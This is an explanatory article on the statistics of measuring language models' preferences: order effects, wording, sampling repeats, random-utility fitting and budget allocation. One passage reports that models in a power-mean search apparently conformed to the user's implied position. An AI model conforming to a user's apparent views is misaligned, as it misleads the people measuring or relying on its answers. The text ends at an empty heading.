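# How to Elicit Preferences from Language Models: Number of Queries, Question Form, Temperature and Framing

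## What a preference measurement on a language model consists of

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, a sampling routine draws one, and the process repeats with the longer text. Chat assistants such as GPT-4o and Claude write their answers this way. Researchers now ask them questions that economists and psychologists have long asked people, such as which of two outcomes they prefer, how they would divide a sum of money, or which task they would rather do. From the answers, the researchers infer a *measured preference*, which is a pattern in the options a model chooses or rates higher under a stated procedure, whether or not the model has feelings.

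Much of this work uses *forced choice*, a question that allows only the listed options, with no "equal" or "it depends". Later studies have reused the template from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It consists of descriptions of two outcomes, the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and an instruction to reply with only "A" or "B". One comparison in the paper is between $3,000 and a car.

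Suppose a researcher sends this question to a model ten times, with the money as option A. Each call is a new conversation with no record of the others. The model answers A seven times and B three times.

The 7 out of 10 estimates the probability that this model answers A, given exactly this prompt and these settings. On each call, the model computes the same probabilities for the next token, perhaps 0.7 for "A" and 0.3 for "B", and the sampler draws a token from them. Temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. At temperature 0, a model with these probabilities would answer A ten times out of ten. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, chance enters earlier, because each sampled word of the reasoning changes the probabilities of the words after it. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses both versions of the question, one for a letter alone and one for reasoning followed by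 a letter.

A model with exactly even odds would answer A seven or more times in about 17% of ten-draw batches, so seven As in ten draws do not yet establish that the model leans toward A. If it does lean that way, the reason may be that A comes first rather than that A is the money. When Mazeika and colleagues swapped the $3,000 and the car, GPT-4o answered A in both orders. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both.

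### Where the answer can change

Order is one of seven layers at which an answer can change while the researcher takes the question to be the same.

| Layer | What changes in the example |
|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing in the prompt, only the sampler's draw |
| Order of options | The car becomes option A and the money option B |
| Wording | "Which of these choices would you select?" replaces "Which option do you prefer?" |
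| Answer format | The model marks a five-point scale, or reasons before it gives a letter |
| Surrounding context | The choice comes up while the model is writing a news article |
| Instrument (the whole method of asking and scoring) | The model ranks a long list of outcomes at once instead of choosing within pairs |
| Model version | The provider replaces the model behind the same name |

The layers differ greatly in how much they affect the result. Rewording had little effect when Mazeika and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o. The values they fitted to the model's choices correlated highly across phrasings, option labels and seven languages. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, report that the choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt among nine open-weight models. The order of the options affects some models more than others.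 Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, asked 20 models which of two questions they would rather answer. Six of the models favoured one position so strongly that they would pick the option in that position at least about 76% of the time if the two options were otherwise evenly matched.

Measured preferences can also depend on the context in which a choice arises. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected over 1.2 million pairwise decisions from five models, presenting the same choice in the course of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. The rates at which the models traded one outcome for another (for instance, how many lives in one region equal one life elsewhere) shifted by a median factor of 2.47 across contexts, far more than they did with paraphrase or temperature. Researchers can hold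 the model version fixed only where the provider allows it. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, used a dated snapshot of GPT-5.4 because an undated model may change between queries without notice.

### Random and systematic error

Sampling noise is a *random error*. It pushes the share of As up in one batch and down in the next, and it averages out: quadruple the repeats and its typical size halves. An effect of order or format is a *systematic error*. It pushes every repeat of a prompt in the same direction, and more repeats leave it exactly where it was. Roughly,

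observed share of A = target probability + shifts from order, wording, format and context + sampling noise,

and repeats act on the last term alone. A thousand calls to GPT-4o with the $3,000 always in first place would yield a very precise and quite misleading finding that it prefers the money. A thousand with the car in first place would yield the reverse.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put survey questions to five models at temperature 0, three times each. They varied only whether the answer scale ran upwards or downwards and whether the model had to reply with a number or with the text of the option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts frequently exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the average answers of people in different countries. These shifts were systematic error, and there was hardly any sampling noise for further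 repeats to reduce.

A researcher can correct for bias from option order or wording by varying them and averaging the results. Putting each option first in half of the calls cancels a constant bias towards one letter. Wordings do not come in pairs of opposites, so the researcher has to write several, and precision then depends on the number of wordings as well as the number of repeats.

What counts as an error also depends on what one wants to measure. If the aim is to learn how a model will choose while it drafts news articles, the news setting is part of the question, and leaving it out distorts the result.

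### Why researchers record a choice as a probability

To write down "prefers the money" would discard the difference between seven in ten and ten in ten. Researchers therefore usually record a probability for each pair, and they then need some account of how the probabilities for many pairs hang together. *Random-utility models* provide one. They assume that each option has a fixed value plus random noise, and that on any given occasion the option with the higher total wins. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues fit, known as Thurstonian, the noise follows a normal distribution, so that

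P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ).

Here μ is an option's average value, σ² is the variance of its noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a gap in value into a probability. Equal averages give a 50% preference, and a gap of about 0.52 standard deviations of the combined noise gives a 70% preference.

A model's answers may not fit these assumptions. If x beats y 70% of the time, y beats z 70% of the time and all three options are equally noisy, then x should beat z about 85% of the time. If z instead beats x more than half the time, the three preferences form a cycle, which no assignment of values can reproduce. The usual test of coherence is therefore to fit the values to some of the pairs and check how well they predict the rest.

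The Thurstonian model also assumes that an option's value doesn't depend on which option it is compared with or where it appears in the prompt. A habit of answering "A" violates that assumption. Mazeika and colleagues repeat each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0 and average over both orders before fitting the model. Wang and colleagues fit the closely related Bradley–Terry model with a separate term for position, which shows the size of the bias. This is an advantage because, after averaging, a model that always answers "A" and a model that answers at random both come out at 50%.

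### Three purposes, and the stability each one needs

One reason to measure a model's preferences is to predict what it will do, which requires that the preferences it expresses when asked also hold when it acts. Slama, Souly and colleagues tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They had five models compare 72 entities to which a person might donate, and then, in separate calls, asked the models for donation advice. The two rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. Refusals also followed preferences, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. But accuracy on reading questions, where a right answer would send money to a given entity, rose with preference in two models, fell in one and showed no relation in the other two. On complex agentic tasks, preferences had no effect. They may have predicted advice well partly because choosing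 which of two entities to recommend is nearly the same task as choosing which of two one prefers.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models' choices predict their effort. Random-utility models fitted to the choices of seven language models predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The same language models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the piece won. Blind judges preferred the piece written for a highly ranked outcome in 51.2% of decided comparisons, with a confidence interval that included 50%. The language models were able to write better pieces, since a plain exhortation to make an effort won 76.8%. Choices can therefore be highly consistent within one instrument without predicting effort. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making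 in Large Language Models* (2026) compares elicited preferences with moves in the final round of games, where there is no later round to plan for. The predictions were wrong there too, most consistently on the model's own monetary payoff.

Other researchers use models as stand-ins for survey respondents. For this use, a model's consistency with itself matters little. Its answers have to relate to people's answers in a way that someone has checked for the population and model version in question. Abdel Haq and colleagues checked this with pairs of life stories that varied in income, length of life and other attributes. GPT-5.4's choice predicted an American respondent's choice better than another respondent's choice did. Part of that advantage could come from a model being less noisy than a person, so they separated noise from accuracy and estimated that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's choice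 in roughly 86 to 92% of pairs. They collected the model's answers before publishing the human results, so it is implausible that the model learned those results in training. The claim covers population averages, not individuals. It also doesn't justify using a different model. Huang and Diggans studied air travel, restaurants and consumer products, and found that each model's most probable outcomes settled quickly under repeated sampling but that different models agreed little on what those outcomes were.

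The third purpose concerns the models' possible welfare, that is, whether things can go well or badly for them. Wang and colleagues note that preferences may be a basis for claims about welfare, but take no position on whether models have experiences. They required each model to carry out the task it chose. At equal output length, models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. Claims about welfare require the most stable preferences. Because they are about the model and not a particular prompt, the preference should recur across wordings, contexts and instruments. If it reverses between a bare question and a vlog script, researchers have to explain which answer reflects the model's preference, and the bare question has no special standing. Trhlik and colleagues found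 that their neutral condition produced its own pattern of judgements rather than the average of the other conditions.

### Whether the answers deserve the word "preference"

The always-A answers are an example of this dispute. Mazeika and colleagues interpret them as expressing indifference in a format that has no option for it, because fitted values predict held-out choices better when such pairs count as 50–50. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which includes order and label checks on 30 models, argues instead that a model whose choice flips with the order "is not expressing a preference" and is responding to surface form. The better fit is a good reason to score these pairs as ties, but it doesn't show whether the model is indifferent or just tends to pick a particular letter when two options are close, because both would produce the same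 answers.

The argument for the word "preference" is that a model's answers to some pairs predict its answers to others, which arbitrary answers would not do. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Wang and colleagues also found fewer cycles in more capable models, using tasks that the models had to perform. For occupational tasks, however, the correlation weakened to an insignificant −0.25 when they excluded models with strong position bias.

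Khan and colleagues object that the question format can produce the apparent structure in a model's preferences. *Utility Engineering* had reported that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues also obtained a hierarchy of countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but on a five-point scale GPT-4o marked "No preference" for every pair. They conclude that such outputs are largely "constructed responses" to the way the question is asked. However, their experiment averaged ratings and did not re-estimate the original exchange rates, and both results are compatible with a slight preference that GPT-4o shows only when it cannot choose a midpoint. The midpoint format is not neutral either. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do LLMs Want?* that training for helpfulness biases models towards socially desirable answers, and declining to rank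 nationalities is surely one of those. Khan and colleagues' result is still a strong reason not to call the hierarchy a deep value on the basis of forced choices alone.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a preference. Wang and colleagues define it as a disposition to choose one thing over another. Cook and colleagues state that language models "don't actually want anything", but still estimate preference parameters from how models divide money, using a random-utility model to separate noise in the choices from the underlying tendencies. Trhlik and colleagues would speak of "context-conditioned measurements". Zhou and Ackerman ask whether a preference gives the model any incentive. The seven models they tested had orderly rankings of outcomes, but these rankings had no detectable effect on the quality of the models' work.

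## The arithmetic of repeats, wordings and comparisons

A researcher with a limited number of calls can use them to repeat one prompt, try more wordings of the question or compare more pairs of outcomes. Before making the first call, the researcher can use short statistical formulas to predict how much precision each choice adds.

### The precision of a choice share

Take again the model that chose $3,000 over a car in seven calls out of ten. Score a call 1 when the model takes the money and 0 when it takes the car, and write p for the probability of a 1. The average score is then p. Since 1 and 0 are their own squares, the average squared score is also p, and the variance of a single score is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging n independent calls divides the variance by n. The standard error of the observed share, which is its typical distance from p, is therefore

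√( p(1 − p) / n ).

If a model chooses A with probability p = 0.7, the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is 0.145 for 10 calls and 0.046 for 100. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so with ten calls it runs from about 0.42 to 0.98. A margin of 0.05 requires 1.96² × 0.21 / 0.05², or about 323 calls. The formula fails when the observed share is near 0 or 1. If all ten answers are A, it gives a standard error of zero, yet a model with p = 0.74 would produce that result about 5% of the time.

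Learning only which option leads can take far fewer calls. At p = 0.7, the majority of 15 calls picks the money 95% of the time. At p = 0.9, three calls do slightly better. At p = 0.55, reaching 95% takes about 270 calls because the two options are chosen almost equally often. Testing whether the lead is statistically significant requires more calls. At p = 0.7, a researcher needs nearly 50 for an 80% chance of rejecting even odds at the usual 5% level.

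### Dividing a budget between wordings and repeats

All of this holds for one prompt. Usually the researcher cares about the question and not about one way of putting it, so the target is the average of p over all reasonable wordings. Suppose that half of these wordings give the money a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.5. The target is 0.7. Each wording lies 0.2 away from it, so the variance between wordings is 0.2² = 0.04. The variance of a single call within a wording is either 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 or 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which averages 0.17. If the researcher draws K wordings at random and repeats each R times, the variance of the overall share is

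between/K + within/(KR).

A budget of 100 calls allows these designs, among others:

| Wordings × repeats | Variance from wordings | Variance from sampling | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 0.0400 | 0.0017 | 0.204 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.0040 | 0.0017 | 0.075 |
| 100 × 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0017 | 0.046 |

Every design has 100 calls, so sampling noise is the same in every row. The designs differ only in the number of wordings, and an unrepresentative wording affects the result less when there are more of them. With a single wording, the researcher gets a share near 0.9 or near 0.5 and calculates a standard error of 0.03 or 0.05 from the simple formula. The true standard error is 0.204, but the researcher can't detect the discrepancy from the data.

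With the total number of calls T fixed, K equals T/R, and the variance becomes (R × between + within)/T. This grows with R whenever wordings differ, so one repeat per wording is best. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) derives this result for estimates of the distance between two language models, but the argument applies to any average over prompts. The derivation assumes that independent prompts are available without limit and require nothing beyond the calls themselves. Independence matters for preference studies because a hundred light paraphrases of one template may all share its leaning, in which case they reduce the variance only as much as far fewer independent wordings would.

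The formula also applies only if the researcher wants to generalise to wordings not yet tried. If the target is the average over a fixed set of wordings, such as the ten that a product uses, the between term drops out, leaving a variance of within/(KR).

One call per wording cannot separate variance between wordings from variance between repeats of the same wording. A 70–30 split over 100 wordings could come from a model whose answer to each wording varies from call to call, or from one that always answers a given wording the same way, with 70 wordings going one way and 30 the other. Telling these apart takes at least two calls on some of the wordings.

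It also cannot recover the average strength of a preference, only the average share. Suppose that a model picks y over x 60% of the time in nine contexts out of ten, and picks x 99.3% of the time in the tenth. The average share for x is 46%, so y appears to lead. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, the gap in value between x and y is the logarithm of the odds of picking x. The gap is −0.41 in each of the nine contexts and about +4.96 in the tenth, which averages to +0.13 in favour of x. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study this problem for leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes. With one vote per context, no number of contexts is certain to reveal which model has the higher average utility. With repeated votes, one can estimate the gap in each context and average the results. But if the estimates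 have to stay within a fixed range, they are biased near its ends, and the repeats needed per context grow at least as fast as 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking has to resolve. Aiyer and Shao correct the estimators so that the number of repeats grows only with log(1/Δ), and prove that no method can do better in the worst case.

One repeat per wording is therefore the right design for estimating a choice share. A researcher who wants average utilities across very different contexts needs several repeats in each context, and has to assume that the Bradley–Terry formula correctly converts choice shares into utilities.

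### When a new prompt costs money

Wordings are seldom free, since someone has to write them and check that they still ask the same thing. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, work out the best number of repeats for this case. If a new prompt costs c_p and a call costs c_g, then K prompts with R repeats each cost K(c_p + R·c_g). For a fixed total cost, the variance is proportional to

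(between + within/R) × (c_p + R·c_g).

More repeats shrink the left bracket and enlarge the right one. The product is smallest at

R* = √( (within/between) × (c_p/c_g) ).

Zhou and colleagues estimated the two variances on 99 programming problems, which 16 models attempted five times under each of two prompts. Here the cost of a new prompt is the cost of a new problem with reliable tests, and the "between" variance is the variance in difficulty across problems. The ratio of within to between variance was 0.28, which gives R* = 0.53 √(c_p/c_g). Repeating a problem is therefore worthwhile once a new one costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a call.

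The square-root rule applies to preference studies, but the constant 0.53 does not. In the programming benchmark it comes from, the models on average got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of problems, so repeats had little noise to average out. The temperature was also low, at 0.3. In the example of the money and the car, the ratio is 0.17/0.04 = 4.25, so the constant is √4.25 ≈ 2.06, almost four times as large. If a new wording costs as much as ten calls, this constant gives six or seven repeats, while 0.53 gives fewer than two.

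A rough estimate of the costs is enough, because the variance changes slowly around the optimal number of repeats. If adding a wording costs as much as ten calls, the optimum in the example is six or seven repeats per wording. Using three would raise the standard error by about 7%, and using ten would raise it by about 2%.

The same two variances limit how much repetition can help with a fixed set of prompts. Going from one repeat to infinitely many divides the variance by at most 1 + within/between. The median of this limit was 1.34 in Zhou and colleagues' data, so unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. In the example the limit is 5.25, and the interval could shrink by 56%. Repetition therefore helps more on preference questions where a model wavers than on programming problems, but only new wordings can narrow the interval beyond the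 limit. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs per prompt to estimate both variances before deciding how to allocate the rest of the budget.

### A comparison of allocations on a benchmark

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested such planning against known answers. The main test used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice examination questions, and asked how to divide a fixed number of calls among questions, prompt variants and repeats. With one model at one temperature, and leaving out some smaller terms, the variance of the average score is roughly

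item/N + wording/V + (item × wording)/(NV) + noise/(NVR)

for N items, V prompt variants and R repeats. The wording term covers effects that a variant has on all items alike, and the item × wording term covers effects peculiar to one item. Adding items does nothing to the wording term. For a preference study, where an item is a pair of outcomes, this means that a template which tilts every answer in one direction will still do so after ten thousand pairs.

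Messing compared three ways to allocate model calls. The first two used a single prompt; one asked every question three times, and the other asked each question once, which left room for more questions. The third, a guided allocation, used variances estimated in a pilot study and put each further call where the formula predicted the largest gain. Differences among questions made up about 80% of the variance and prompt wording only 2.7%, so the guided allocation added questions first and turned to new prompt variants when the questions ran out. Asking everything three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the guided allocation at every budget. Asking each question once stopped reducing the error after all the questions had been used, and at larger budgets the error was about twice that of the guided allocation.

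The small share for wording depends on which prompt variants are included. Messing excluded a fifth variant that lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, because many responses to it broke off before giving one. If those responses had counted as wrong answers, the share of variance due to prompts would have been 70%. Variance between prompts is meaningful only if the variants ask for the same thing in the same format. A faulty variant is harder to spot in a preference study because there is no answer key.

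For a safety benchmark where language models judge the responses, Messing projected that moving from one prompt and one judge to three of each, without repeats, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Messing also computed ordinary 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. With 2,000 matches, the intervals contained the target value only 78% of the time, less often than with 100 matches, because the extra data narrowed them around the average of one arbitrary configuration.

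These tasks have right answers or human votes to compare against, so the percentages may differ for preferences. Running a pilot, estimating the variance and then choosing an allocation does not depend on those percentages.

### From pairs to a scale of values

A study that ranks many outcomes also has many pairs to compare. A set of m outcomes contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 outcomes make 4,950 pairs, and asking about each pair in both orders with ten repeats takes 99,000 calls. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios with ten calls per pair, for a total of 102,960 calls. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* would have required about 2.5 million calls to cover every pair in both orders with ten repeats.

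If a model's answers were perfectly consistent and noise-free, a sorting algorithm would be enough to rank the outcomes. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) notes that merge sort recovers a complete ranking of m outcomes with a number of comparisons proportional to m log m. For 100 outcomes, that is fewer than 600 comparisons. Merge sort repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones and skips any pair whose order follows from earlier answers. One mistaken answer can therefore misplace a whole run of outcomes, with no later comparison to correct it. The ranking also doesn't show how far apart the outcomes are.

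The Thurstonian model tolerates noise and estimates how far apart outcomes are in value. It describes 100 outcomes with 100 average values and 100 variances, while a complete set of pairs supplies 4,950 observed shares. Fitting adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the shares. Because there are so many more shares than unknowns, the researcher can skip most of the pairs and predict them from the fitted values. This assumes that gaps in value add up, so that the language model's choices between x and y and between y and z carry information about how it would choose between x and z.

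Mazeika and colleagues choose the pairs adaptively:

1. They begin with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, collect the answers and fit the model.
2. Among the pairs not yet asked, they look for those whose fitted averages are close together and whose outcomes have so far appeared in few comparisons.
3. They draw a batch from these pairs at random, collect the answers and fit the model again. They then repeat the search, relaxing the criteria if too few pairs qualify.

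Close pairs are the most informative because the answer is uncertain. If the fitted values already imply that a model would choose $500,000 over $10 in 99.9% of calls, asking again adds almost no information. With the same number of queries, this procedure predicted choices more accurately than selecting pairs at random.

Adaptive selection favors close pairs, where models tend to answer "A" regardless of content. This fills the data with comparisons that are sensitive to option order, so averaging over both orders becomes essential. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) also cites Bramley's warning that choosing comparisons this way biases the statistics and inflates reliability scores. Setting the test pairs aside before the adaptive search begins avoids this. Zhou and Ackerman did so in their replication of the method, which had 136 to 168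 outcomes per domain. They reserved a random 5% of pairs for testing and fitted the values to a median of about 9,100 presentations for each model and domain. Presenting all pairs in both orders would have taken 18,000 to 28,000 presentations, even without repeats.

### What the fitted values revealed

Mazeika and colleagues applied the method to 18 open-weight and five proprietary models and found that coherence rose with general capability, as measured by MMLU scores. More capable models gave more decisive answers, which varied less between versions of the same comparison. Their choices formed fewer cycles, and the fitted values predicted their held-out choices more accurately. The prediction test counts a pair as correct if the outcome the model chose more often has the higher fitted value. It therefore checks the order of the outcomes more than the distances between them.

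Another test used lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. If values behave like utilities in the economist's sense, a lottery's value should equal the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The gap between the two shrank as models became more capable. This is stronger evidence of structure than a good fit, because the Thurstonian model doesn't force lotteries to obey this rule. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the most capable models named the outcome with their highest fitted value more than 60% of the time.

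The exchange rates between lives, which Khan and colleagues later disputed, depend on a further assumption about how value grows with quantity. Mazeika and colleagues fit the value of N units of a good as a·ln(N) + b, with a separate a and b for each good, and then calculate how many units of one good match a given quantity of another. If two goods have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power (difference in b)/a. A tenfold rate, such as the roughly ten American lives that GPT-4o appeared to trade for one Japanese life, corresponds to a difference in b of 2.3a. Because the difference is in an exponent, a modest error in the fitted values, from sampling or question format, multiplies the exchange rate instead of adding to it. The exchange rate can therefore be very imprecise even when the ranking of outcomes is precise.

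The deeper assumption is that each model has one scale of values. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) challenges this with data from seven open-weight models, which compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes and people in moral dilemmas. The paper tests for strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if a model usually picks x over y and y over z, it should pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Nearly every combination of model and task violated this condition by more than sampling noise could explain, and the violations remained when the prompt and option order were held fixed. A statistical model that draws one of several internally consistent orderings for each answer often predicted held-out choices better than a single ordering did.

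The test's condition must hold in a Thurstonian model if all options are equally noisy, but Mazeika and colleagues give each option its own variance, so their model can violate it. Suppose that x and y have averages of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, while z has an average of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 3. Then x beats y 92% of the time and y beats z 51% of the time, but x beats z only 64% of the time, which breaks the condition even though all three options are on one scale of values. No such scale can reproduce an outright cycle, however, and Chawla and colleagues report one. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. This is compatible with *Utility Engineering*, which found cycles to be rare only in the largest models. On the moral dilemmas, the estimated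 number of orderings a model needs was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. When a model needs several orderings, the fitted value of an outcome is an average over them, and more comparisons make that average more precise but don't make it describe any single answer.

### Searching for a single parameter

Stronger assumptions reduce the number of questions further, and without them there can be too many questions to ask. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proves that when two utility functions are known only to rise with each of d objectives, any procedure that reliably finds the best compromise between the two functions needs, in the worst case, an amount of information that grows exponentially with d.

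Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, go to the opposite extreme and assume that a single unknown number governs a model's choices about distributing harm. If group g suffers a loss s_g and has a known weight w_g, the total badness of an outcome is

( Σ w_g · s_gᵖ )^(1/p), with p ≥ 1.

At p = 1 this is the weighted average loss, the utilitarian standard. As p increases, the largest loss counts for more, and in the limit only the worst-off group matters.

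Each choice narrows the range of p. Suppose there are two groups of equal weight. Under an equal policy, both groups lose 6. Under an unequal policy, one group loses 10 and the other loses nothing. A utilitarian prefers the unequal policy because its average loss is lower, 5 against 6. An egalitarian prefers the equal policy because its largest loss is 6 rather than 10. The two policies are equally bad at p ≈ 1.36, so a model that chooses the unequal policy has a p below 1.36, and a model that chooses the equal one has a p above it. The next question uses two policies that are equally bad at a p inside the remaining range, as in a binary search.

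Ten such answers can distinguish about a thousand positions, so the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. Becquey and colleagues measure precision by the largest difference that two values of p can make to the badness of any outcome, because moving p from 1 to 2 matters far more than moving it from 101 to 102. They prove upper and lower bounds on the number of questions, and these bounds nearly coincide when the permitted error is small. In trials with GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout, the search reached an error of 0.0001 after ten questions or fewer on average, and never took more than 25.

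Ten calls are enough only if every answer is right. If a model answered each question in line with its p 90% of the time, all ten answers would be right in only 35% of searches. Taking the majority of five independent calls at each step would raise this to about 92%, but would take 50 calls. Even 92% is optimistic, because the search moves towards policies the model is nearly indifferent between, where its answers are least reliable. Becquey and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where repeating a question reveals little of this uncertainty.

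Becquey and colleagues also found that the final value depended on which dilemmas the model saw first. In a disaster-relief scenario, all four models came out as approximately utilitarian when the search began at p = 1, and tended to be more egalitarian when it began at the other end. They suspect that the models were conforming to the user's apparent position, and suggest asking some random dilemmas beforehand to weaken the effect. Two searches on the same model can therefore give very different estimates, even when the error within each search is 0.0001. Researchers can detect this only by running the search from several starting points.

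## Resampling studies of how many repeats are enough

To plan a study with the formulas for precision, a researcher needs to know how much a model's answers vary, which is unknown before the first call. A resampling study measures this directly. The researcher sends one prompt to a model several hundred or several thousand times and keeps the answers as a pool, then draws ten answers at random from the pool, averages them, and repeats the draw many times. The spread of these averages shows how much the results of separate ten-call studies would differ. Repeating the process with draws of 20, 50 or 100 answers shows how fast the spread shrinks as the draws get larger, without another call to the model.

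Five studies from 2026 that used this design or a similar one arrived at very different numbers of repeats per prompt, from one to several hundred. Some of them didn't measure preferences, but sampling noise behaves the same way in image ratings as in choices between outcomes.

The largest pool of repeated runs comes from research on university teaching. Hirschenberger, Segal and Ben Zion (2026), in *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate photographs of lecture boards from 1 to 10 for readability, order and visual elements. They ran the prompt 5,000 times on a single image. The model rated readability 9 in 4,324 runs and 8 in the other 676, a standard deviation of 0.34. The error of an average over N runs fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N, as expected in theory. They chose 50 runs per image because the curve seemed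 to them to flatten there. At 50 runs, the standard error is 0.05 points for readability and 0.07 for visual elements, where the scores varied more.

### Why the recommended numbers differ

The number of repeats needed depends partly on the prompt, because some prompts produce far more varied answers than others. Hirschenberger and colleagues also ran their prompt 150 times on one image from each of 32 courses. The standard deviation of the readability score, as a percentage of its mean, ranged from 0 to 12.8% across these images, compared with 3.9% for the image with 5,000 runs. The number of runs required grows with the square of this percentage, so the most variable image would need about 550 runs to match the relative precision that the 5,000-run image reached with 50, while the least variable would need one.

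Audits of the brands that language models recommend show a similar range. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) proposes a standard protocol for these repeated-query audits and reviews earlier ones that used 5, 10 or 40 repeats. In an audit of gender bias, the standard deviation of the brand count across repeats ranged from 0.49 to 3.67. Estimating the average count to within one brand takes hardly more than one repeat at the lowest standard deviation and about 52 at the highest. The audit used 40 repeats for one set of prompts and 10 for a later set, which *The Dice Roll Method* treats as a natural experiment in whether the repeats were adequate. But the two sets contain different prompts, which could also explain a difference in stability. Drawing subsamples of ten from the sets of 40 would isolate the effect of the number of repeats.

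The number of repeats needed also depends on whether the researcher wants one answer or an average over many items. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees (age, education, role and so on) and had each model fill in a 68-item questionnaire once as each person. To check whether one pass was enough, they put 30 profiles to the models 20 times each. They calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the simulated people rather than between repeats of the same person. Across the 31 models with repeated answers, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, with a median of 0.87.

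These figures support a single repeat for averages over the panel. At 0.87, even unlimited repeats would narrow the standard error of a 100-person average by only about 7%, because most of the variation lies between people. At 0.52, they would narrow it by 28%. Claims about one simulated person need more repeats. For 90% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between the profiles, each person needs two repeats at 0.87 and nine at 0.52.

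Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave every repeat a new random seed. This is sensible when software stores answers and reuses them for identical calls, as theirs does. Otherwise, 20 repeats may be the same stored answer returned 20 times, which would make the model look perfectly stable.

The lecture-board study could also have used averaging to make fewer calls. Its main results are for whole courses, which have an average of 47 images each. If the images are about equally noisy, running each of 47 images once gives a course average with about as little sampling noise as the score of a single image run 50 times.

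A third reason is the statistic. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, to four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each run was one conversation that covered the whole questionnaire, and Libovický treated it as comparable to one human respondent. Two measures of the distance between model and human answers settled at different speeds when Libovický compared LLaMA 3 with American respondents:

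- The *mean squared difference* puts all answers on a scale from 0 to 1, squares the gap between the model's average and the human average on each question, and averages over questions. It took about 100 runs to come within 0.005 of its final value.
- The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* compares the full distributions of answers. It took several hundred runs.

Estimating a distribution takes more runs than estimating an average because a distribution includes rare answers. An option that a model picks 1% of the time is missing from 37% of 100-run samples.

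Small samples also bias the squared difference between the model's average and the human average upwards, because squaring stops positive and negative sampling errors from cancelling out. The expected excess is s²/n, where s is the standard deviation of the answers and n is the number of runs. If s is 0.3, the expected excess is 0.09 with one run, which is more than the distance of 0.059 that Libovický found for LLaMA 3 when it reasoned before answering. With ten runs it is 0.009, as much as the distance between the American and British populations. Too few repeats therefore make a model look less like people than it is on average, and Libovický notes that most earlier studies used between one and ten. Subtracting s²/n from each squared difference removes the bias without further calls, although the estimate remains noisy.

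### Criteria for calling an estimate stable

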